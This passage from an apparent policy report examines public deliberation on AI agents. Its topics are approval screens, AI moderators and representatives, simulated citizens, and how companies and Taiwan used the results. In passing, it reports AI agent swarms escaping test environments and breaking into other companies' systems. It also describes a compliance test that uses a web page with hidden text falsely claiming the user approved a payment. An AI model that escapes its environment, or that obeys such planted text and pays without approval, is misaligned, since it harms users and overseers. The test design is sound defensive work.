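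Participants in Yan's study saw what each action involved, including the amount of money and the recipient, and still approved many actions that nobody had requested, so there is a limit to how much a better approval screen can help. There is also no comparable record of people approving real purchases. Nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic observed through its general service for developers were for programming, and no more than a few per cent were for e-commerce.

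### What deliberation adds, and where it conflicts with use

In both the Global Dialogues and the industry-wide forum, people wanted agents to ask for approval when the stakes were high. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two projects were independent, because the Collective Intelligence Project was involved in both. But if a company only wants to know whether most people would like to approve risky payments, a survey gives much the same answer as a forum for far less money.

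Deliberation adds more when the answer has exceptions. Some participants in the wearables forum, for example, made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled wearers. A respondent who has a few seconds to choose between "ask" and "act" is unlikely to think of such exceptions. Deliberation also brings in people other than the user. Respondents to Wheeler's survey said what they would hand over to their own agents, and Anthropic's records cover the programmer using the agent, so neither source can show what the recipient of an agent's email would want.

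When records of use conflict with what people say in a forum, the records show only what people preferred among the options on offer. Economists call such choices revealed preferences, and often trust them more than what people tell a pollster. But a programmer who can only approve each command or turn off the questions altogether, and who turns them off, may have preferred to be asked about deletions and nothing else. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

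The forum's participants had the opposite limitation, because they did not have to use the approval steps they favoured. Their wish for control over risky actions is good evidence of what they want a safeguard to achieve, but poor evidence that a confirmation screen achieves it.

A future forum could narrow the gap by lending participants a shopping agent for a month beforehand and planting a few wrong purchases, with refunds guaranteed. The organisers would then tell each small group how many of the mistakes its members had caught. If they learned they had caught one in seven, some people might drop the approval step, while others might ask for a screen they could read.

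## Experiments with AI moderators and AI stand-ins for citizens

Existing forums already take many hours and reach only a few hundred people, and lending participants a shopping agent for a month beforehand would require even more resources. Researchers are therefore testing how much of the work software can do. In the most limited experiments, it only moderates while people talk to each other. In others, it writes the group's conclusion, speaks on a citizen's behalf or replaces the citizens altogether.

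### Moderating without a person

The best evidence on automated moderation comes from Finland, where 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel taxes in November 2023. The organisers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, join a video call with one, or use Stanford's platform, where software manages the speaking queue. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, from Sitra, the Finnish public innovation fund, reports that opinions shifted in the same directions in all three settings. For example, support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lifting the duty on diesel fell.

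The match may not be exact. Each setting had about 220 people on average, so if their opinion changes varied as much as in the earlier calculations, two settings could differ by almost half a point on a 0 to 10 scale without the difference being statistically significant.

The software's task was also limited. Gelauff and colleagues modelled the software on Stanford's instructions to human moderators, who must not give opinions, add information or correct false statements. It writes no summaries, and it refers reports of abuse to a human supervisor. Following such instructions takes little judgement, so the software's success is weak evidence about AI that decides which arguments a group should hear.

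*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials in which groups spent ten minutes discussing online whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot called Alex introduced arguments that nobody had considered. This broadened the range of arguments, even when the bot was labelled as an AI. Such a bot could help a group that has overlooked something, such as what an agent should do when its user can't be reached, though a wider range of arguments can still favour one side.

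### Writing down what a group agrees on

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly from Google DeepMind, describes an AI system that drafts a group's shared view. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system takes about 15 minutes per question.

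1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank them.
3. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves, which produces a winner.
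4. Participants privately criticise the winning statement. The system writes revised versions, participants rank those, and they finally choose between the original winner and the best revision.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they were beginners and had no round of criticism in which to improve their drafts. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

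Participants' criticisms improved the AI mediator's text. In a further experiment, participants preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so their preference did not come only from having put more work into the text. Groups also ended up less divided after mediation, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

Participants write only to the machine and never talk to one another, so it replaces their discussion as well as the mediator. Unlike a deliberative poll, it also aims for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that seeking consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

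The search for consensus could also produce statements about AI agents that are too vague to settle what a developer has to decide. Suppose one participant wants to approve every purchase, another only those over £100, and a blind participant none at all. All three might endorse the statement "Agents should seek approval for significant purchases in a way that suits the user", but the developer would still not know where to set the limit.

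The result also depends on how the machine counts predicted votes. It can use the Schulze method, which always elects the option that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. For the seven participants who ranked three checkout rules earlier, this method would choose approval before payment, which beats both alternatives by four votes to three, whereas counting points would favour time to cancel. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) see an advantage in an explicit rule because organisers can change it, for instance to give a minority more weight. They also acknowledge that, after the round of criticism, the system already gave minorities more weight than their numbers would justify.

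### Who stays away

People who have used the Habermas Machine tend to like its statements, but organisers first have to persuade people to take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberation, each randomly attributed to a person or to AI (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). When AI did the task, respondents were less willing to take part, by 0.30 points (about 15% of a standard deviation), and expected a lower-quality deliberation. They were especially hesitant about AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers consider one of its most promising uses, but it made little difference to them whether a person or AI checked facts.

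The respondents had only read about AI-run deliberation and might have liked it better after trying it. But most people invited to take part in one won't have tried it either, and cities such as Washington, D.C., have already used AI-assisted platforms. The reluctance came mainly from people who saw few benefits or many risks in AI. An organiser who checks only age, gender and education could easily not notice that these people are missing.

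If AI moderation keeps sceptics of AI away, it could distort the results of a forum on agents. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population is sceptical of AI, and that AI moderation deters one in five of the sceptics who would otherwise have come. Sceptics then make up 40 of every 90 participants, or 44%. If 90% of sceptics and 60% of everyone else want agents to get approval before making a payment, measured support falls from 75% to 73%, which hardly matters. On a proposal that 80% of sceptics and 20% of the others support, it falls from 50% to 47%, which turns a tie into a narrow defeat. Organisers could correct for this by asking people about their attitude to AI before telling them who will moderate, then using the answers when weighting the results.

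*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are partly practice in listening, reasoning and running a discussion, and that even people who take part get less of that practice when software takes over. It supports using AI to translate speech or privately advise an inexperienced facilitator, but opposes AI that decides who speaks or tells a group "what you said". The argument is plausible but largely untested. The Finnish experiment can't settle it, because people's opinions could shift in the same way in all three settings even if those with a human moderator learned more about running a discussion.

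*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests having participants talk through their own views with an AI before they join a discussion with other people, a use of AI that Chwalisz and colleagues favour. The experiment compares these participants with people who reflect by following written instructions and with people who go straight into the discussion.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

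*Habermolt* (2026) argues for delegating deliberation to AI representatives. It notes that mediators like the Habermas Machine save organisers time, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

A system at MIT delegates only part of the deliberation to AI. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and work, then predicted how far they would support proposals such as a higher minimum wage. A display showed these predictions alongside recordings of the interviewees. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their wishes, those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, but they did not consistently become more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The display combined predictions with recordings, so hearing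 other people may have made the decisions easier to accept, with the predictions adding little.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let agents conduct the whole discussion. Each agent first interviews the person it will represent, then joins a written discussion with other people's agents. The agents use aliases and send one message each per round. After each round, a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafts a policy and revises it in response to the arguments.

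The researchers first tried this on rules for swarms of AI agents, which they chose because swarms had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. In 1,000 discussions, the agents proposed requiring human approval for swarms' high-stakes actions, penalizing agents that cause harm, and protecting agents that report another agent's misconduct, as human whistleblowers are protected.

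No member of the public took part in this test. The agents represented invented people whose life stories a language model had written, and the same invented people judged the results. They were very easily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because everyone already agreed. The demand for human approval is therefore a proposed rule, with no evidence that the public wants it.

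To produce real disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget instead. On AI and privacy, for example, the agents split 100% among consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each, the differences add up to 40 points. The researchers subtract half of this total from 100, so the group's split is 80% similar to what the person wanted. They used this similarity to measure an agent's influence.

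In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later in the round and stating preferences as numbers also helped, though exaggerated preferences helped less than honest ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. With this many discussions, even a slight advantage can be statistically significant, so these advantages may be small.

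Political equality is still a problem, because citizens who know what to tell their agents, or can afford better models, gain more influence than others. If everyone learns what to tell their agents, this advantage may disappear, but the discussion may become longer and less cooperative. Organisers could limit message length and give every agent the same model, but it is harder to stop people from telling their agents not to compromise.

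### What 746 people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and 746 passed an attention check. Participants went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI safety budget.

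| Process | What the person does | Who else contributes | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argues for their own view | Four AI agents playing other citizens | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Answers an interview, then an agent argues for them | Four AI agents playing other citizens | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answers an interview, then one AI writes the policy | Four mock interviews with AI personas | 6.1 |

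Most people preferred to take part themselves. Being represented closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between being represented and taking part directly.

The 68% recovery figure comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. Based on the study's effect sizes, the recovery was about 40% in ratings given during the processes and about 58% in the final side-by-side comparison. Representation still beat the single AI on every measure, but it may recover only about half of the satisfaction people lose by not speaking for themselves.

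In "direct discussion", each person argued with four AIs, and some found it difficult to keep up. Nobody in the experiment deliberated with other people. When the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer that to using their agent, they were evenly split, but most had to imagine what deliberating with other people would be like, whereas they had just tried the agent.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote that "my agent was steamrolled", and another felt no agency after the short interview. People whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, and less cooperative agents had also gained extra influence in the simulations. This preference for uncooperative agents makes citizens less likely to voluntarily instruct their agents to be reasonable.

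Participants can be satisfied with the process without having reached a considered opinion. The agent represents the views a person gave in the interview, before hearing anyone else. If another agent makes a good argument, the person isn't there to hear it, so their own agent has to predict whether it would have persuaded them. Participants' own budgets changed by 13.9 points on average when an agent represented them and by 15.4 points when they argued for themselves, though some of the change in each case would probably have happened anyway.

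### Replacing the panel

A simulation replaces citizens with AI agents. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this approach against South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They selected 498 respondents from the first survey to match the panel's mix of age, sex and initial opinion. For each respondent, they created an agent with that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the person's opinion of the reactors.

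The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a second version, each agent wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's. The researchers ran everything with six language models. The table shows what share of those who took a side favoured resuming construction.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
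|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% | 27.9–48.6% |

The simulation failed from the start. Nobody could reliably infer a person's view on nuclear power from five facts, and the individual errors did not cancel out in the average. Two models given the same 498 people produced averages 60 points apart, a far larger difference than the real panel's entire deliberation made.

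The panel's overall support for the reactors barely moved during the real three-day session, while all six sets of agents shifted, finishing with a majority for halting construction. When the agents could not hear one another, they still ended up within nine points of the result they reached with discussion, so most of their shift did not depend on it. When the researchers showed agents an argument against their position and labelled it as their own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched sides. Fewer switched when the same argument came from another participant than when it had no source.

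The real session was much richer, with moderators, expert presentations and questions, which might explain some of the difference in how opinions changed, but not the wrong starting opinions. When asked directly, all six models correctly identified that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so they didn't fail because they didn't know the outcome.

In a separate test with personas based on Korean census data, Jang and colleagues found that the personas' answers varied too little. With one model, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose an identical pair of policy options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. A simulated forum on AI agents could therefore include the right number of older women but give most of them the same preferences about what an agent should do.

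The simulated discussions produced varied arguments on both sides, which could help a designer looking for a missing safeguard. Jang and colleagues caution that they could not test whether real people would make similar arguments.

### Asking agents about agents

Both polls on AI agents, in 2024 and 2025, ran on Stanford's platform, so software moderated even the human deliberations on how far to trust agents. This is only mildly circular, since participants don't have to trust the software's judgement for it to manage a speaking queue. But the Finnish comparison was about drugs and fuel, and people might react differently to automated moderation when the subject is AI. An organiser could test this in the next forum on agents by giving half the groups a human moderator and comparing support for approval steps between the two halves.

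Using AI to summarise what participants say requires more trust. If participants say they don't want agents near their savings, a model could summarise this as a wish for "appropriate safeguards", and a company reading only the summary would think they accept agents under some conditions. Participants can catch and correct such a change if they see the summary in draft. Organisers can also have people read a random sample of transcripts and write their own summary to compare with the model's.

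Sending an AI agent to a discussion of what agents may do assumes that agents may speak for people there. Some citizens may believe that no agent should speak for anyone on an important matter. Even an agent that put their case perfectly would be doing what they object to. If they stay away instead, the forum loses their view, and the remaining agents represent people who were already willing to delegate. A high satisfaction score from those people can't show that the public accepts delegation.

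Using simulated citizens here is almost circular, because models would be estimating how far people trust models, and their estimates might reflect how developers trained them to talk about AI. A result in favour of strict limits would be no more reliable than one in favour of autonomy. Jang and colleagues could discover their agents' errors only because South Korea had held the real poll. On a new question, such as what a shopping agent should do while its user is asleep, an organiser would still have to ask people to check whether the simulated answers were accurate enough.

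Using AI agents to help decide what agents may do is only partly circular, because people can judge some of what agents produce without trusting the agents. For example, people can judge a proposal to protect agents that report other agents' misconduct on its merits, whoever suggested it. An organiser could have agents draft a long list of safeguards, then ask a small group of people to remove the useless ones and add their own. The organiser could then put the combined list to a human sample, in random order and without labels showing which suggestions came from agents and which from people.

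## What companies have done with the results

When a forum finds that people want to approve high-stakes payments, the company that funded the forum can quote the finding in a press release, send it to its checkout designers, or change the checkout or a published rule about what its agents may do. It can also use participants' judgements to train or test a model. Meta says its forums "inform" its products and policies, which could mean any of these.

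It is easy to find a company quoting a result, but the quotation shows only that the company liked it. Outsiders usually can't see what a product team did with a report. They can see a changed product or rule, but to credit the deliberation they also need some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway.

### Meta's forums

In its overview of the Community Forums, updated in March 2026, Meta credits them with one specific product change. It says the 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the creator tools on its Horizon platform. The evidence for the forum's role is Meta's own statement. Any company that runs virtual worlds has its own reasons to curb harassment, so Meta might have added the tool without a forum.

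For the three forums on generative AI and agents, the overview lists dates, countries, sample sizes and questions, but no resulting change. Meta says in general terms that it takes findings to teams across the company, so by its own account they have at least reached product teams. It promises updates and says the effects may take time and be spread over several decisions. This is plausible for topics as broad as Meta's, but that breadth also makes influence hard to trace. If Meta adds a memory setting to one of its agents, outsiders can't tell whether the 2024 forum influenced the decision.

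A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an online publication, observed the 2023 forum and found some participants confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to the results. Meta had not agreed in advance to follow up. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights at the time, said people would understandably want to see "that a company is truly committed to using the results".

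Meta has made a firmer promise about its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputed posts. It has pledged to carry out the board's decisions unless that would break the law. The board's recommendations don't bind Meta, and the company drew criticism for not following one to suspend the account of Cambodia's prime minister. A forum's percentages are much vaguer than a ruling on one post, so Meta could hardly promise to obey them, but it could promise to respond to them.

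### The partners of the 2025 forum

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the results of the industry-wide forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said they "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which are security, privacy and safeguards. This is a use of the results in publicity, and a result that confirms what a company was already doing does not show that the public changed anything. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said the forum showed how companies and researchers can make agents responsive to people's needs. Neither named a product or rule that would change, though it may have been too early to do so when the results were released.

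The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta and Cohere among the partners that used insights from the Project's Global Dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". If so, the findings reached the people who test models. But the claim comes from the organization that produced the findings, and it doesn't identify a test that either company changed.

The forum's sponsors are also drafting industry guidelines together, which could be a more concrete result. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, which Siu co-wrote, describes the group doing this work, a Safe AI Agent Consortium whose core members include all six sponsors as well as Anthropic and Stanford. According to the paper, insights from the forums are expected to guide "both technical and policy frameworks".

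The guidelines could match what participants said without being based on it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* describes the forums in North America and India as future events, yet it already recommends that large transactions and clinical recommendations automatically trigger human review. To show that the forums influenced the guidelines, the consortium would have to point to something its earlier plans lacked. One example might be a rule that agents should ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

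### From about 1,000 Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Siu describes this in Tech Policy Press as having the public draft a constitution. In Anthropic's training method, a constitution is a list of principles. A model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Anthropic had previously chosen the principles itself.

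In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used an online platform to propose principles and vote on one another's. Researchers merged duplicates, reworded the popular statements as instructions and trained an experimental model on them. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles, which shared about half of their ideas with the public's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

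The second model makes this good evidence of influence because it shows roughly what the company would have produced without the public, which nobody can see for mute assist. The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In its March 2024 documentation for the Claude 3 models, the company reported adding one principle informed by the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

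Participants voted without a briefing or a discussion, so their principles do not count as considered opinions in Fishkin's sense. They were also thinking about what a chatbot should say and gave little thought to what an agent may do.

### OpenAI's rules and the public's rankings

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In 2023 it offered grants for experiments in public input, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions later pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The exercise OpenAI has described most fully is from August 2025.

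According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which participants did not read, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so its rankings may have matched participants' views where the Spec's text does not.

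Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and a reasoning model each drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the software vendor LLMBase, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

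An OpenAI document links one rule change, which the company calls a clarification, to public input. OpenAI also disclosed requests it had turned down. However, it defines a clarification as a change of wording where participants' wishes already fit the Spec's principles. Participants did not get what they wanted on the two requests that would have required more than a clarification.

OpenAI had a serious reason to refuse the political request. Participants judged single answers and did not have to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of individually tailored messages. But a deliberative poll would have included that argument in its briefing, and participants could have decided whether it changed their minds. OpenAI itself says future work needs to give people more context and more time to deliberate.

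The request for erotica shows why timing alone is poor evidence of influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced such a feature two months after the exercise, which could have looked like a response to the public. But Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was backing away from the idea, after problems in testing and as it turned towards business customers.

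The 2025 exercise did not deal with agents' autonomy. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), lists the twelve principles that the prompts covered, such as fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. None is about spending money or acting without approval. The Model Spec has rules on both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company adds rules in response to new capabilities and products, such as autonomous agents. It also says that public feedback, including from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", has led to many changes, but does not list them. The August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions new guidance on teenagers and on false premises but does not say whose feedback prompted it.

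### Tests built from public input

A company can also use public input to measure how its models behave, without changing its rules. In the August 2025 exercise, participants rated criteria that a good answer should meet and could write their own. Hitzig and colleagues cleaned up the criteria and published a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, then used it to compare models in the GPT-5 family.

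To score an answer, they add up the criteria it meets. Each criterion counts for its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Suppose one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, while 16 people give another an average rating of 6. The first scores 10 × 1 = 10 and the second scores 6 × 2 = 12. Adding up the ratings would have put the second ahead by 96 to 10. The formula therefore protects unusual views, but it also gives a lot of weight to ideas that no other participant saw, because people didn't rate one another's criteria. Participants did not choose the formula, and Hitzig and colleagues say there may be better ones.

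They then checked the scores with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, when chance would give 50%. It matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The scores are therefore more useful for predicting a group's preferences among a model's answers than one person's.

The Collective Intelligence Project builds similar tests on a platform called Weval. One exercise, in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI, produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. The organisation says Weval's evaluations influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but doesn't say which models or decisions. It plans to extend the platform to test whether agents accurately represent the people they act for.

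Companies don't have to act on a score, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better. Still, a published test has an advantage over a published finding because outsiders can rerun it on the next model.

### From "ask me first" to a permission table

Agents need more exact instructions than any forum has given. The table below illustrates this with a shopping and payments agent. The agent, amounts and times are invented, but the table starts from the 2025 finding that safeguards such as approval made people more open to risky tasks. The last column marks what the public did not choose.

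| Action | Can it be undone? | What the agent does | Choices the public did not make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, compare, fill a basket | Yes, except for any data it shares | Acts without asking | Counting this as low-risk, although shops may get the user's postcode |
| Buy an item for up to £25 with free returns | Yes, until the return period ends | Buys it and tells the user | The £25; treating a return as undoing; telling the user only afterwards |
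| Buy a dearer item, or one the shop won't take back | Partly or not at all | Waits for approval of this item at this price | Giving returns as much weight as price; approval of a basket and not of a budget |
| Make a purchase that takes the week's unapproved spending above £75 | Depends on the item | Waits for approval | The £75; counting by the week |
| Reorder medicine | Rarely | Waits for approval and never changes the product or strength | The ban on substitutes |
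| Pay a person, or a company for the first time | Rarely | Waits for approval of the recipient and amount, with a fingerprint | Having no minimum amount; requiring a fingerprint |
| Move savings, borrow or invest | Often not | Refuses | Leaving out a task that some participants might accept with approval |
| Get no answer to a request for approval | – | Cancels after 12 hours and tells the user | The 12 hours; cancelling instead of waiting or asking someone else |

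The £25 limit comes from the earlier example of a shopper who catches most wrong purchases when she approves them. The limit was £100 for a shopper who approves most baskets without reading them. The developer has to decide which shopper to design for, or keep the limit at £25 and make the approval screen clearer. A forum that only asks people whether they want to approve purchases can't settle this.

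Reversibility also needs a definition. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) prefers actions the agent can easily undo on its own over those the user would have to do extra work to undo. By that standard, buying shoes with free returns is only partly reversible, because the user still has to post the parcel.

OpenAI's rules also show that a developer could ask users to approve a whole task at the start. They require an agreed "scope of autonomy", ideally recorded with the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may act and the maximum cost. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings, and asks once whether to go ahead. A single "yes" then covers the flights, the hotel and the transfers. Under the table above, the agent would stop before each payment over £25. OpenAI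 argues that constant requests to approve trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. It published this version of the rules before the 2025 forum, so the forum cannot have led to it.

The developer also has to decide what to log. For each purchase, the agent could record the user's request, the limits in force, the basket and price on the screen, the user's answer and when they gave it, and the payment. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* proposes that agents also record the reasons for their decisions. Such a log helps to settle disputes, but it also preserves a pharmacy order that the user told the agent to forget. The developer might delete the product's name after the return period and keep only the amount and the approval. The public has not chosen what the log contains, how long it lasts or who can read it.

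A test of compliance could then use simulated shops. The developer gives the agent 300 purchases that require approval, including some awkward ones:

- a price that rises between the user's approval and the payment;
- a £40 pair of shoes that the shop charges in two payments of £20;
- a web page with hidden text claiming that the user has already approved;
- a user who never answers.

A simple program checks whether every payment has an earlier approval for the same item, recipient and amount, and the agent fails if any payment lacks one. An agent that asked about everything would pass this check, so the agent also gets 300 cheap, returnable purchases, and the developer counts how often it asks for approval needlessly.

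Passing the test would not prove the agent is safe. An agent that skips approval 1% of the time would still get through 300 purchases without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Over a million purchases, it would make about 10,000 payments without approval. The developer could reduce this risk by having the payment service reject any payment without a matching approval, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The test also doesn't show whether users read what they approve. The public did not choose the number of trials, the pass mark or the awkward cases.

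OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants whose rankings led to them. A developer could check its own proposals by showing the draft table and the test results to a new mini-public. Most people have never thought about where to set an approval limit, but they can say whether £25 seems too high for their own household.

### Who asks, and who has to answer

Critics object that companies consult the public on their own terms. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of deliberations commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that governments, too, rarely begin such exercises willing to accept whatever citizens propose. In her view, this puts "a ceiling" on the deliberation before participants are chosen. With companies, it also matters which issues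 they raise and when. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics of the 2023 forum with Stanford.

The 2025 forum asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Like the 2024 question about proactive agents, these questions assume the products will exist.

Companies can reply that lawmakers should decide whether to permit a technology. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reports that OpenAI, in its 2023 call for grant applications, described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation". That division of labour is sensible if lawmakers take up the question. In the meantime, companies decide for themselves whether to launch each feature, as OpenAI did with erotica. A forum could therefore include "do not offer this yet" among the options for each task without asking participants to vote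 on the company's whole business.

Organisers say that outside vetting, published results and an academic convener protect against bias. Vetting helps catch errors and slanted arguments. But the Collective Intelligence Project, one of the groups that vetted the 2025 briefing, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and the industry-wide forum itself among its partners. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and don't show that the briefing was biased, but they make reviewers less likely to ask whether the companies should build the product at all.

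Publishing the results lets outsiders see when a company ignores the findings. This protection is weak for the 2025 forum as long as the public has only short summaries. An academic convener adds some protection, because it can refuse a loaded question and has a reputation to lose. But Stanford, which convened the forum, also belongs to the consortium writing the companies' guidelines. Siu herself argues that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage deliberation.

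A well-run forum can still have no effect, so none of these protections refutes the charge that companies invite participation for show. Adopting every finding doesn't refute it either, because the company may have asked only about things it already intended to do. A company that refuses a request and explains why may have taken the public more seriously. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI "initial steps" towards democratic governance of AI. That seems fair, since in both cases the company kept the final decision.

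### Commitments that outsiders could check

A company can keep the final decision and still let others see whether the public influenced it. Democracy Technologies suggests that companies commit in advance to a specific response. Such a commitment could include the following:

1. Before recruiting participants, the company names the decision that is still open, who will make it and by what date.
2. It deposits its existing plans with an outside body, so that someone can later compare them with what it did.
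3. Participants can add proposals of their own, and can answer "do not offer this yet" for any task.
4. The convener publishes the wording and results of every proposal, with the control group's answers, whether or not the sponsors like them.
5. Within six months, the company replies to each main finding, says whether it will adopt, adapt, postpone or refuse it, and gives its reasons.
6. For each change, it identifies the product setting or the dated version of the rule, and marks the details that its own staff decided.
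7. It publishes a test of the new rule that outsiders can run, and announces it if it later weakens or withdraws the rule.

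## What governments and standards bodies have done with the results

Governments can put a recommendation into law, and they leave more evidence of how they reached a decision than companies do. Bills, hearings and votes have dates, so outsiders can often check whether a rule was planned before the public asked for it. The documents may show a formal reply, a change to the text or neither. A change is good evidence of influence only if it came after the deliberation, matches what participants wanted and was missing from earlier drafts.

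### Taiwan's poll on false information

The strongest claims that public deliberation influenced law come from Taiwan. On 23 March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, held an online deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI against false information and deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). The ministry's *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that organisers used the government's official number to text 200,000 randomly chosen people and received 1,760 valid replies. In the end, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 groups on Stanford's platform.

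The sample was broadly balanced by age, gender and region, but about 88% of participants had been to college. The organisers wanted about half of participants to need a computer or the internet for work, as in the national workforce, but 93% did. They did not weight the answers by education or computer use, so the results are weak evidence of what Taiwanese people who rarely go online think.

After deliberating, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must therefore have agreed with both (85.3 + 86.2 − 100), although only one party can have primary responsibility. The organisers had made the choice between platforms and government the first topic of discussion, but their questionnaire didn't require participants to choose.

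Support for most proposals fell by a few points, which the ministry describes as a move towards caution. The only large change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use on content and data, which fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. The ministry published no control group results, but a fall of 27.5 points is unlikely to have happened without the deliberation. A legislator could have learned about most of the other majorities from the first survey.

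### Two laws and their dates

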